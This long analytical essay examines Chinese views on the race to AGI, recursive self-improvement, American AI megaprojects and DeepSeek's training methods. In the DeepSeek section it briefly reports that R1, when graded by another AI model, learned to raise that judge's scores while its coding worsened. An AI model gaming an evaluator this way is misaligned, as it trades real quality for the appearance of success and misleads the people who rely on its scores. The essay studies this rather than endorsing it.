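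The most striking example is Wuhan, an inland industrial city that *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes as a test bed for AGI. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei began supplying AI to the city's factories and laboratories. A second group, led by Peking University, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a model of a virtual society of millions of people that uses data from individuals and public services. Officials could use it to test policies or monitor crowds. The developers hope that AI will become more intelligent by learning from every part of city life, and that it will then help run the city better and learn more as it does so. They also want to give the AI values that suit the Party.

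Hannas and colleagues take this and DeepSeek's success as confirmation that the two countries are racing to AGI. The project shows that state-funded scientists want AGI and have a theory of how to get it. But the city would have reason to pay for better factories and closer surveillance even if AGI never emerged. Hannas and colleagues report mostly practical results of that kind, such as the 200 or so industrial "solutions" that the main AI computing centre had helped to develop by September 2024. The centre then had a capacity of 400 petaflops, which is useful for a city but tiny compared with an American frontier cluster. It is roughly the capacity of 400 Nvidia H100 chips, if the figure refers to the arithmetic normally used in training.

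### What the companies want

Executives have talked about AGI much more plainly than officials have. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in early 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was AGI, which he expected to do more than 80% of what humans can. By September, Johnson recounts, he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He argued on commercial grounds that AGI would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up half of the world's GDP. Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on cloud computing and AI hardware over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. Wu has an incentive to promote AGI, since Alibaba sells the computing that believers in it will need.

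Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek set out his views in more detail in a private talk to investors in May 2026, which lasted nearly four hours. DeepSeek did not confirm that a transcript leaked in July was genuine, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. But an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents to two Chinese reporters, 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. In their version, Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI, and that its products are by-products.

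Liang compared the development of AI to a staircase. The 2025 step was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The 2026 step is agents, which use software to carry out tasks. The next is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as people do. After that, Liang expects a "singularity", when a model can do almost everything people can and develops its own successor. He places robots on the final step.

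How gradual the staircase is depends largely on the speed of its fourth step, recursive self-improvement. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026), a collection of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang, reports that he spoke of a "gradual singularity", which would give rivals time to follow. The compilers warn that their wording may differ slightly from the original, and the passage that 李 and 温 printed lacks the word "gradual". This one adjective in a leaked transcript is too little to show that Liang rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion.

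Liang did not treat AGI as imminent. When an investor asked when continual learning would arrive, he gave no date and said researchers all over the world were working on it. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and had a twentieth of the computing power. He thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, but said this would still not be AGI.

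### A slower route through robots

Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that many Chinese researchers have a different picture of how AGI will arrive. Americans usually imagine recursive self-improvement as code written and tested inside data centres. The Chinese researchers expect a longer loop. A model first learns from images and sound as well as text, and builds a "world model" that lets it predict the results of an action. It then gets a robot body, and the results of the robot's actions train the model, which makes the robot act better. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has described almost exactly this loop. Wu Yongming argues that self-improvement cannot run on stored data alone, because stored data contains only what people have already expressed. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and the heads of state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai also give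 robots an essential role.

If the researchers Qian cites are right, a sudden winner is much less likely. A program can run thousands of software experiments overnight, but a robot learning to repair engines has to practise on real ones, and somebody must first build the robot and find it a workshop. Simulation would speed this up, but these researchers think the physical world gives richer training than any simulation. The leader's AI would then improve about as fast as factories could make robots and businesses could put them to work. Rivals would see this happening and have years to respond. This would remove the mechanism that, in the third step of the American argument, turns a lead of months into a permanent one.

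A slow race can still have a winner, though. A country with ten million working robots would collect experience that a country with ten thousand could not easily copy, and that lead might last longer than a lead in software. China would be more likely to hold it because of its huge manufacturing base.

Qian thinks circumstances helped shape the Chinese theory. Companies that are short of chips but close to factories have an incentive to believe that robots matter more than computing power. American companies, with plenty of chips and less manufacturing, have the opposite incentive. The popularity of either theory at home is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

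Chinese opinion is also more divided than a summary of Qian's essay might suggest. Liang expects self-improvement before robots, and he reportedly thinks world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance and Tsinghua, published a plan for self-improving AI called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports that they consider coding the clearest route, because software tests give immediate results while results in robotics and medicine take longer. This is essentially the American view, whereas Qian had written that Chinese researchers rarely present coding as a silver bullet. The new paper suggests either that opinion had shifted since the spring or that her sample missed some views.

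She also warned that Chinese laboratories could be working on self-improvement without calling it that. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute announced an AI system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The AI company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither announcement used the term "recursive self-improvement", so a search for the phrase would have missed both.

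### Self-improvement by name

By the autumn, Chinese companies were openly using the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan in September and set aside 60% of it for this work, AI普瑞斯 reports. The company plans to have its models produce training data, improve the software they run on, and build training environments for their successors.

A week later its founder, Tang Jie, announced a first result. An agent driven by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of moving a smaller model onto Chinese chips, and in two weeks the system's throughput had risen 3.2 times, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" now existed. People still set the goals and reviewed every risky change. The gain was large, but faster software mostly makes a model cheaper to run,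 and two weeks of engineering cannot show that each improvement makes the next easier to find. In November Tang called self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

Tencent similarly says that Hy4, a model it previewed in August, took part in every stage of its own development, from the choice of training methods to the low-level code, according to 字母榜's *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了* (2026). In October, Tencent researchers described a more controlled experiment. They had a small Alibaba model attempt command-line tasks and kept only the attempts that passed every check. The model then wrote instructions based on its successes and tried the tasks again from scratch. After two rounds of this and further training, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard test, rose from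 zero to nearly 20%. 字母榜's *用阿里当基座，腾讯混元实现了“小RSI”* (2026) notes that the researchers tried the method on only one model, and that nobody yet knows whether it works on a large one such as Hy4.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen 2026), a survey by 35 Chinese researchers, finds that AI systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making further ones, but that studies do not yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates. The researchers sorted 491 papers into five levels, from AI that carries out upgrades designed by people to AI that redesigns the improvement process itself. Three-quarters of the papers fell into the lowest two levels and about 6% into the highest.

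Access to chips still limits all this work. *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (硅星人, 2026) reports that on 18 November Tencent's managers said newly tightened restrictions on advanced computing would affect every Chinese developer and might delay their next model. Three days later Tencent's AI team told developers that the next model would be much larger. Tencent would have had less to worry about if self-improvement could already replace computing power.

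### Timing and the prize

Some leading Chinese companies clearly want AGI, and the state pays for some research on it. There is less evidence that people in China expect it soon. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, said Chinese researchers were less concerned than Americans with AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion. He was speaking in 2025, around the time China turned down Nvidia's H20 chips and well before the companies' announcements this autumn. In September 2026, Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, still saw a difference between Americans and China's leaders. He said in the interview collection *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Americans fit each new development into a story about AGI, whereas China's leaders have not started from that conclusion, though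 AI has become the technology they care about most.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe, a view he said made him an outlier. He also called them fast followers that hope to build on American labs' work on safety and security. If a company believed that the first to reach AGI would win everything, it would be unlikely to choose to follow, though a company without enough chips may have no choice.

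Liang's remarks to investors suggest that he does not expect a single winner, at least in business. He said that anyone who tried to keep the benefits of AI to themselves would be abandoned by history, and that DeepSeek would be content to be one of several giant companies. He also thought Anthropic's early lead in coding agents would soon disappear. But he was talking about markets and prices, and a founder is unlikely to discuss with investors whether AGI could give a state military dominance.

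The closest the leadership has come to a claim about being first is a phrase Xi used at a Politburo study session in April 2025, 占领先机、赢得优势. 先机 means an early opportunity, and the phrase contains no word for "decisive". Johnson translates it as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", which sounds very like the American argument, but elsewhere in the same article renders it as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi evidently sees a benefit in moving early in AI, but leaders say the same about many industries in which they expect rivals to survive.

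## Chinese reactions to American AGI and AI megaprojects

At the same study session, Xi told officials to make full use of the "new whole-nation system", the Party's term for concentrating government, companies and research institutes on a technological goal. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai 2025) quotes the remark in its survey of American policy. Xi therefore seems to agree with part of the second step of the American argument, that a concentrated national effort gets results. But several Chinese experts doubted that the big efforts Americans proposed or announced would work.

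Size alone would not establish the second step, because a government would also have to know roughly what it was building, bring together the people able to build it, and finish before rivals who might be spending less. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Chinese commentators had four American moves to respond to. People compared three of them with the Manhattan Project, but only the first was a plan to build AGI.

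### The Manhattan Project recommendation

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI before China. The Commission only advises Congress, so the proposal carried no funding.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not respond at its briefing the next day. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024* (2024) contains questions about Russia's nuclear doctrine, Xi's visit to Brazil and a Chinese initiative on cross-border data, but none about the Commission, and Lin did not raise the subject.

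China Daily covered the proposal on 28 November in *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024). The article's only comment on the proposal came from an American, Anthony Moretti of Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania, who said that a country that considers everything a threat has nowhere to go in terms of cooperation. The only Chinese expert quoted, Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, talked about trade. The Commission also wanted to end China's normal trading status, which could have meant tariffs of at least 35% on Chinese goods. For most Chinese exporters, that was a more pressing danger than an AGI programme that Congress might never fund. Neither Moretti nor Yang Nan discussed whether such a programme could succeed.

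### Stargate

Stargate is a joint venture, led by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle, to build data centres and power supplies in the United States. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, and the partners planned to spend $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years, according to Ni's Global Times report, *特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划*.

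Stargate again went unmentioned at the Foreign Ministry's next briefing. Reporters asked about tariffs, TikTok and the Panama Canal, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025* (2025). The Global Times reporter there asked about an alleged Chinese spy in the Philippines. Three weeks later another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was working hard to advance AI, took its safety seriously and opposed drawing ideological lines. But Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) shows that he was responding to a speech by Vice President JD Vance in Paris, not to Stargate.

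Party media reacted sooner, and at first respectfully. Global Times' *US’ $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition* (2025), published on 23 January, quoted analysts who thought the size of the investment could give American AI a big boost. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Washington saw the next three to five years as a window in which to dominate the world market and widen its lead over China. He was talking about market share and technical standards, not AGI. The article also mentioned a new Chinese state fund for the AI industry, apparently the one that later invested in DeepSeek. The fund had 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), less than 2% of Stargate's headline figure, though that figure was an ambition and the fund was only part of Chinese spending.

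The tone changed within two weeks, after DeepSeek released a model that was cheap to train and did nearly as well as the best American ones. In *美国能否打开“星际之门”存在变数*, published in the Chinese edition of the Global Times on 5 February, Zhu Shuai (2025) observed that people were suddenly talking much less about Stargate. Zhu, whom the newspaper identified only as a science and technology worker, credited the partners with experience and expected demand for computing to keep growing. But he doubted that the full $500 billion would appear, citing the doubts of Elon Musk, who was then working for Trump. In *排他性思路违背全球AI发展潮流*, another opinion piece in the Global Times, Zhang and Li treated Stargate as half of a strategy in which Washington builds at home and denies technology to competitors.

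Li Zheng (2025), deputy director of the Institute of American Studies at CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank, made a more general argument on 17 May in *“星际之门”困局需合作才能解*. He wrote that Trump's tariffs had raised the cost of building data centres by 5% to 15%, and that Stargate, unlike the Manhattan Project, had to earn its money back from customers, many of them in countries that might retaliate against the tariffs. In nuclear and space technology, he thought, the goals and technical routes were clear, so heavy spending gave the leader a growing advantage. In AI, the favoured route had changed several times in a few years and DeepSeek had found a cheaper one, so the country that spent the most might not lead.

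Li Zheng's point about revenue can also count in favour of the AI projects. A government had to pay for the whole of the atomic bomb before it got anything in return, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and investors may fund them for longer than a legislature would. But he gave the older programmes too much credit for securing a lasting lead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and it launched the first satellite but lost the race to put people on the Moon. If being first did not secure a lasting lead even in those fields, the case against the American argument is stronger than he made it.

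Some Chinese experts described Stargate as a state project. Xiao, in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, an article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, called it "a large-scale national initiative" and linked it to a drive to build data centres at "wartime speed". But Stargate is a private venture with the president's support. This matters for the second step, because a company may be able to concentrate money and chips without the difficulties of a government programme. Even if critics are right that bureaucrats would manage a race to AGI badly, OpenAI might not.

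### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which set out more than 90 measures to loosen regulation, speed up data centre construction and get American AI adopted abroad.

Huanqiu, the Global Times' Chinese-language website, responded to the plan mostly by quoting Americans. It quoted Trump's vow to lead the world in AI whatever it took, and then Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, who said that technology billionaires had written the plan for their own benefit. Huanqiu also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Stargate had completed no deals in six months and now hoped to build one small data centre by the end of the year. The lack of deals did not mean American construction had stopped. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, had said in January that ten data-centre buildings were already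 going up in Texas. Relying on American critics let Chinese editors make the plan look bad without saying whether they thought it would work.

Beijing's most visible official response came on 26 July, when Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Cairns reported for CNN that Li said governance was fragmented and countries should agree on a common framework as soon as possible. Li also proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI, according to Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025), which quoted one analyst as saying two camps were forming.

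The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* treats the two documents as rival plans. The timing suited Beijing, but China must have prepared most of its plan before it saw the American text, since the conference takes place every year and three days is too short a time to write a global plan. China's proposal for shared rules gave other governments a reason to prefer its approach whoever was ahead, but it did not answer the claim that a national effort could win the race.

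Chinese officials have since objected more directly to the export part of the American strategy. In August 2026 the Foreign Ministry responded to American demands that countries choose between the two AI ecosystems by saying it opposed forcing them to take sides, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026). South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* describes a Party commentary that warned against dividing AI into rival spheres of influence. These complaints suggest that Beijing takes the competition for foreign customers seriously, but they don't show what it thinks of the competition to reach AGI.

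### The Genesis Mission and Li Yan's objections

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experiments so that AI can speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, materials and semiconductors.

The administration itself compared the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, rejected the comparison in *America's Genesis Mission*, published on the website China-US Focus on 10 December (Li, 2025). He objected to the idea that a method that had worked once, in wartime, would work again for AI. But he wrote that private companies neglect slow and unprofitable basic research, and that it made sense for the government to fill the gap.

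Li Yan began with secrecy. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort to beat Nazi Germany to a weapon, whereas today, in his account, technology, talent and capital move freely and no country can monopolise them. This is overstated, because American export controls exist to stop chips moving freely, and he himself mentions China's restricted access to chips. A stronger argument would have been that Soviet spies got important secrets out of the Manhattan Project even though it was isolated and heavily guarded, and an industry with thousands of employees and many customers would be even harder to isolate.

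Li Yan also contrasted AI, a changing body of technology, with the atomic bomb. The scientists of the 1940s had particular problems in physics and engineering to solve, and they knew what success would look like. AI advances through repeated changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from its use across society. He argued that anyone who tries to direct all this from one central platform probably underestimates how far innovation depends on people in many places trying different things.

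That is a good objection to a programme that bets everything on one method, but the Manhattan Project's managers funded several ways of making bomb material at once because they did not know which would work. An AGI programme could do the same. The goal might also be clearer than Li Yan allowed. "Better AI for science" is vague, but a government could ask for an AI system that does the job of a good AI researcher, and test whether it had one.

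From this he concluded that AI was "not a sprint" but a protracted war, fought over everything from basic research to industry. China could expect to do well in it, with its strong industrial base, solid research and huge market. Mao Zedong used the phrase in a famous series of lectures in 1938, "On Protracted War", to argue that a weaker China could outlast Japan. Such a strategy depends on having enough time, which the country that comes second will not have if the American argument is right.

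Li Yan ended with three practical difficulties for Washington. Trump had cut federal research funding and would leave office in little more than three years, so long-term projects might lose their money. AI needs a great deal of electricity, and parts of the American grid are old or already short of power. Government departments, national laboratories, universities and rival companies would also have to share data and intellectual property that they would rather keep to themselves. These problems are reasons to expect a slow or disappointing programme, but Washington could still finish first if its rivals had worse ones.

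### If AI did the research

Li Yan did not discuss recursive self-improvement, which would affect each of his points very differently. One point concerns the movement of ideas, which now leave a laboratory through its papers, its products and the people who change jobs. If AI did most of the research, a company could employ fewer people and publish nothing, and its discoveries would probably spread more slowly. But the AI systems doing that research would be stored as files, and a thief who copied them could use them for the same research if he had the chips to run them.

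Uncertainty about which technical route to take would be less of an obstacle, because a laboratory with a million AI researchers could try many routes at once and quickly drop the failures. Li Yan was right that progress depends on more than computing power, but in this situation computing power would also run the AI researchers that find better algorithms. The side with fewer chips would also benefit from efficient algorithms if it could discover or copy them.

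Li Yan's argument is most vulnerable where it assumes a protracted contest. A large industrial base is an advantage over ten years but may not help much in six months. It would still matter if AI had to learn through robots in real workplaces, as many of the Chinese researchers Qian studied expect. If software can improve itself inside a data centre, the contest could be over before Chinese factories made any difference. So his argument against the second step partly assumes that no leader will pull away quickly, which is the issue in the third step.

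Electricity would remain the most serious practical difficulty. AI researchers would need power for every experiment, and software alone cannot build a power station. Lu and Cai cite an American estimate that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. Cuts to federal research would matter less, because companies pay for most frontier models. Coordination would also be easier for one company using its own models, chips and data than for a dozen agencies and universities.

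That last point weakens the case for an American Manhattan Project. If a single company could automate its own research, it might reach AGI before the US government had finished negotiating contracts for a national project. A state could still help with power stations, security or money, but the second step would then depend mainly on who has the most chips and the best researchers, and only secondarily on the national programme. Li Yan therefore has better reasons for doubting the Genesis Mission than for doubting that any concentrated effort could win.

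### China's own mobilisation

Li Yan's case is also hard to reconcile with his own government's practice. China built its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first satellite in 1970 through the kind of concentrated state effort that he considered unsuitable for AI, and the Party is proud of both. Xi's "new whole-nation system" updates that tradition. Lu and Cai describe how the state has applied it to AI, with a national fund for Chinese models, chips, computing centres and training, and further funds in several provinces. In July 2025 nearly ten leading chip and model companies formed an alliance to make their hardware and software work together.

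Foreign observers have sometimes made China's AI effort look more like an American megaproject than it is. TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) presented the Bank of China's trillion-yuan plan as a rival to Stargate, although the money was not only for AI. Still, the Chinese government's choice of the phrase "whole-nation system" suggests that it does not distrust concentrating resources.

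The two positions are compatible, since China could sensibly use state programmes to reproduce known technology and leave the search for new methods to companies such as DeepSeek. A state can concentrate its resources well when it knows what it wants, and a country that is catching up usually does. Chinese engineers know that a machine for making the most advanced chips is possible, because a Dutch company sells one. Nobody has yet built AGI, so the best route to it is much less certain. Xi's remark fits this reading fairly well, since in the same sentence he stressed self-reliance and practical applications.

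The distinction would not always protect China's position. If AGI turned out to need mainly more chips and electricity, the Americans would also know what to build, and a concentrated programme would suit them. Not all of China's state effort is about catching up, either. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, for example, has public money to look for a new route to human-like intelligence.

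Li Zheng, also at CICIR, had made much the same contrast between nuclear technology and AI seven months before Li Yan, in a Chinese-language newspaper for Chinese readers. This is some evidence that Li Yan, who was writing partly for foreigners, wasn't simply trying to discourage Americans. At least two CICIR scholars were therefore willing to make this argument at home, even while the leadership was praising national mobilisation.

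### What Chinese scholars think Trump wants

Academic journals have taken the American programmes more seriously than newspapers did. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue, of Tongji University in Shanghai, published their survey in the Pacific Journal (太平洋学报) in October 2025, before the Genesis Mission began. They think three pressures shaped Trump's policy. AI companies had invested enormous sums without knowing whether they would recover the money, so they wanted fewer rules and more electricity. A group they call the "technology right", led by David Sacks, had gained unusual influence in the White House and believed safety regulation helped rivals. China was also catching up with open models that needed relatively little computing power, while Europe, Britain, India and the Gulf states pursued their own plans.

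In Lu and Cai's view, the American goal changed from "staying ahead" (继续领先) to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距) as the gap narrowed. A country that is a generation ahead can tolerate a rival's progress, but one that is only slightly ahead has to stop the rival to be sure of its position. The third step of the American argument, that a lead will last, therefore changes from a prediction into a policy. Because a lead may not last by itself, Washington tries to preserve it by restricting chips, cloud computing, data and visas.

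Lu and Cai's own evidence does not entirely support this. In the summer of 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in return for about 15% of the revenue. They explain this as a way to take business from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while earning money for the American government. That is possible, but a government determined to make the gap permanent would be unlikely to have let its rival buy useful chips in return for a share of the revenue. They are more convincing when they note that Trump's budget office kept some rules on AI risk despite the talk of deregulation, because that is a reason not to treat American slogans as policy.

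In *从技术到权力*, published in the journal Contemporary China and World (当代中国与世界) in 2026, the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong and her co-author Wang Yibo argue that American strategy has moved from a "technology logic" to a "power logic". They write that Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all treated AI as a tool for keeping America's technological lead, though they disagreed about how much to regulate it. In his second term, they write, Trump has come to see AI as national power itself, and as a display of his personal power.

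On this account, the megaprojects form a single programme. Stargate provides computing power, exports of American AI tie other countries to American suppliers, and the Genesis Mission mobilises federal science. Another group at Fudan has called the Genesis Mission "national-level mobilisation" for the AI age. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo add efforts that newspapers seldom mention, such as AI lessons in schools and retraining for workers. They also describe Washington's attempt to take control of AI regulation from the states, where legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills in the first three months of 2026. This programme is much broader than the Manhattan Project, so Li Yan's complaint that AI is too widely dispersed for one central effort applies less to it.

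The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost anything. According to the theory, Trump removes rules on AI companies because he is using the companies to gain power. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On the same theory, Trump was punishing a challenge to his power. Reports in May said that he was considering government reviews of new models because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo counted that as power logic too, but a simpler explanation is that the administration was worried about a danger it had seen.

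Their advice to Beijing is moderate. They want China to keep building technology it controls, take a leading part in international rules for AI, and work with developing countries on technology and standards. Lu and Cai give similar advice but say more about the United States. They recommend joint research to reduce misjudgement, limits on autonomous weapons and AI-driven attacks, continued contact between universities, and an emergency channel modelled on the Cold War hotline. A year later, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced plans for such a direct channel, though there is no sign that he or Beijing took the idea from Lu and Cai.

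Neither Lu and Cai nor Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo ask Beijing to start a crash programme for AGI. Lu and Cai treat AI as a general-purpose technology and do not use AGI to explain American policy. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo mention AGI as a risk that worries governments, not as a prize. Both pairs think Washington is organising to gain lasting dominance, but they expect that dominance to come through chips, alliances and standards.

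## DeepSeek and the claim that no country can keep an AI lead to itself

The United States can keep its lead in AI only if it can stop other countries from learning what American laboratories know. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, made that look very difficult by releasing a model that reasoned about as well as the best one OpenAI was then selling, publishing an account of how its engineers had made it, and letting anyone download the model. American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

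Chinese officials and executives have cited DeepSeek ever since as evidence against the third step of the American argument, that the first country to reach AGI can keep or widen its lead. The evidence is indirect, because DeepSeek had not built AGI. But it is one of the best-documented cases of a follower catching up in AI, because DeepSeek's engineers wrote down most of what they did.

### What DeepSeek's engineers did

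People often confuse two of DeepSeek's models. V3, released in December 2024, is a general language model. R1, released a month later, is V3 with further training in reasoning.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as a "mixture of experts", a network containing many small sub-networks called experts. For each word or piece of a word, a router scores how well each expert suits it and picks the few with the highest scores, and the network blends their outputs. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them at a time. It can therefore hold as much as a very large model while doing about as much arithmetic as a much smaller one.

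In models of this kind, the router can send too much work to a few experts, overloading the chips that hold them while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, which tends to make the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert a small bonus or handicap that affected only how often the router picked it, and adjusted this after every training step. They also stored many numbers in eight bits to save memory and time, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them.

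DeepSeek had good reason to take this trouble, because its H800 chips exchanged data with one another more slowly than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China after the American export controls of October 2022. A year later, the United States banned H800 exports to China as well.

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, the main stage took less than two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.576 million, which many commentators compared with the billions American companies were spending.

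But $5.576 million was the price of one successful run. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that it excluded their earlier research and their test runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and anyone repeating the work would first need a similar cluster. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it omitted research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which had disclosed the omission itself. The misleading comparisons came from people who compared the cost of one company's final run with another's entire budget.

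R1 was the greater surprise. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they took the basic version of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward, with a smaller matter of format also counting, and nobody told the model how to reason. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, to a degree that depended on how each answer compared with the other 15:

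*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, but if 15 are correct, each gets only about 0.3. The model therefore learns most from correct answers to questions it usually gets wrong.

During this training the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it rechecked its work. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English mid-argument, so the engineers added readable examples and more training to produce R1. All this took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental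 price, about 5% of the cost of V3.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reliable way to check answers. When they used another AI model to judge how helpful the answers were, R1 learned to get higher scores from that model while its coding got worse. R1 also improved little on V3 at software engineering, because each attempt took too long to test. An AI has to be good at software engineering to do AI research, so R1 had caught up in only some of the abilities that matter to the American argument.

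Even so, DeepSeek released a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, only four months after o1 came out in September 2024. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning from users and kept the method secret.

### Blockade and breakthrough

On 7 March 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN asked China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, about DeepSeek and technological competition with the United States. Wang is also a member of the Politburo, so his answer has considerable authority. He placed DeepSeek in a line of Chinese achievements that began with the atomic bomb, and said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". He said that a "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies, could not suppress innovation. He also said that nobody should use science to put up an "iron curtain", and that China would share what it had made.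 The Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official transcript as *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025).

Some Americans had already said something similar. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published in the week of the stock market fall, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by making engineers use computing power more efficiently.

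V3 supports this up to a point, since its engineers worked hard to get more out of the chips they had. But the controls may not have helped China overall, because with more chips the same engineers could have used the same techniques on a larger model or run more experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have thought so too, telling the Chinese technology outlet Waves (暗涌) in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

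In the same interview, Liang also argued that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives a company only a short-lived advantage, and that OpenAI's secrecy would not stop others from catching up. He thought a company's lasting advantage was its team, with the know-how it accumulates and a culture that keeps producing new ideas. R1, released six months later, showed that he was right at least about secrecy.

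But if AI takes over research, much of a team's know-how could end up in a model that the company never sells, and the company's lead could last longer than Liang expected.

### What open release can and cannot do

Releasing models openly makes a monopoly even harder to keep. Once thousands of companies have copied a model, neither its maker nor any government can take it back, and a country that wants AI of that quality no longer needs American permission. The US government also could not stop China's pursuit by crippling one firm. Gul contrasts America's three leading AI companies with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China.

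Free equivalents of the best closed models have appeared fairly quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The Decoder reports that the British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

So a company that reaches some level of ability first can expect to have it to itself for only a few months. But by the time a free model matches the company's old one, the company has a better one, which is a problem for the Chinese argument. Open release can end the monopoly on each level of ability in turn and still leave the same company ahead the whole time. That lead matters a great deal to a state worried about a decisive advantage, though it hardly matters for most commercial purposes, because a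 slightly older model may be good enough.

Publication also helps the leader, who can read the same papers and has more chips to try the ideas on. In the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) observes that American companies have learned from DeepSeek about efficiency. Some models from OpenAI and Google now compete not only on ability but also on cost, where Chinese companies used to have a clear advantage.

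### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the DeepSeek argument nine days after R1 came out, in an essay defending export controls. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the question, but his reasoning deserves attention.

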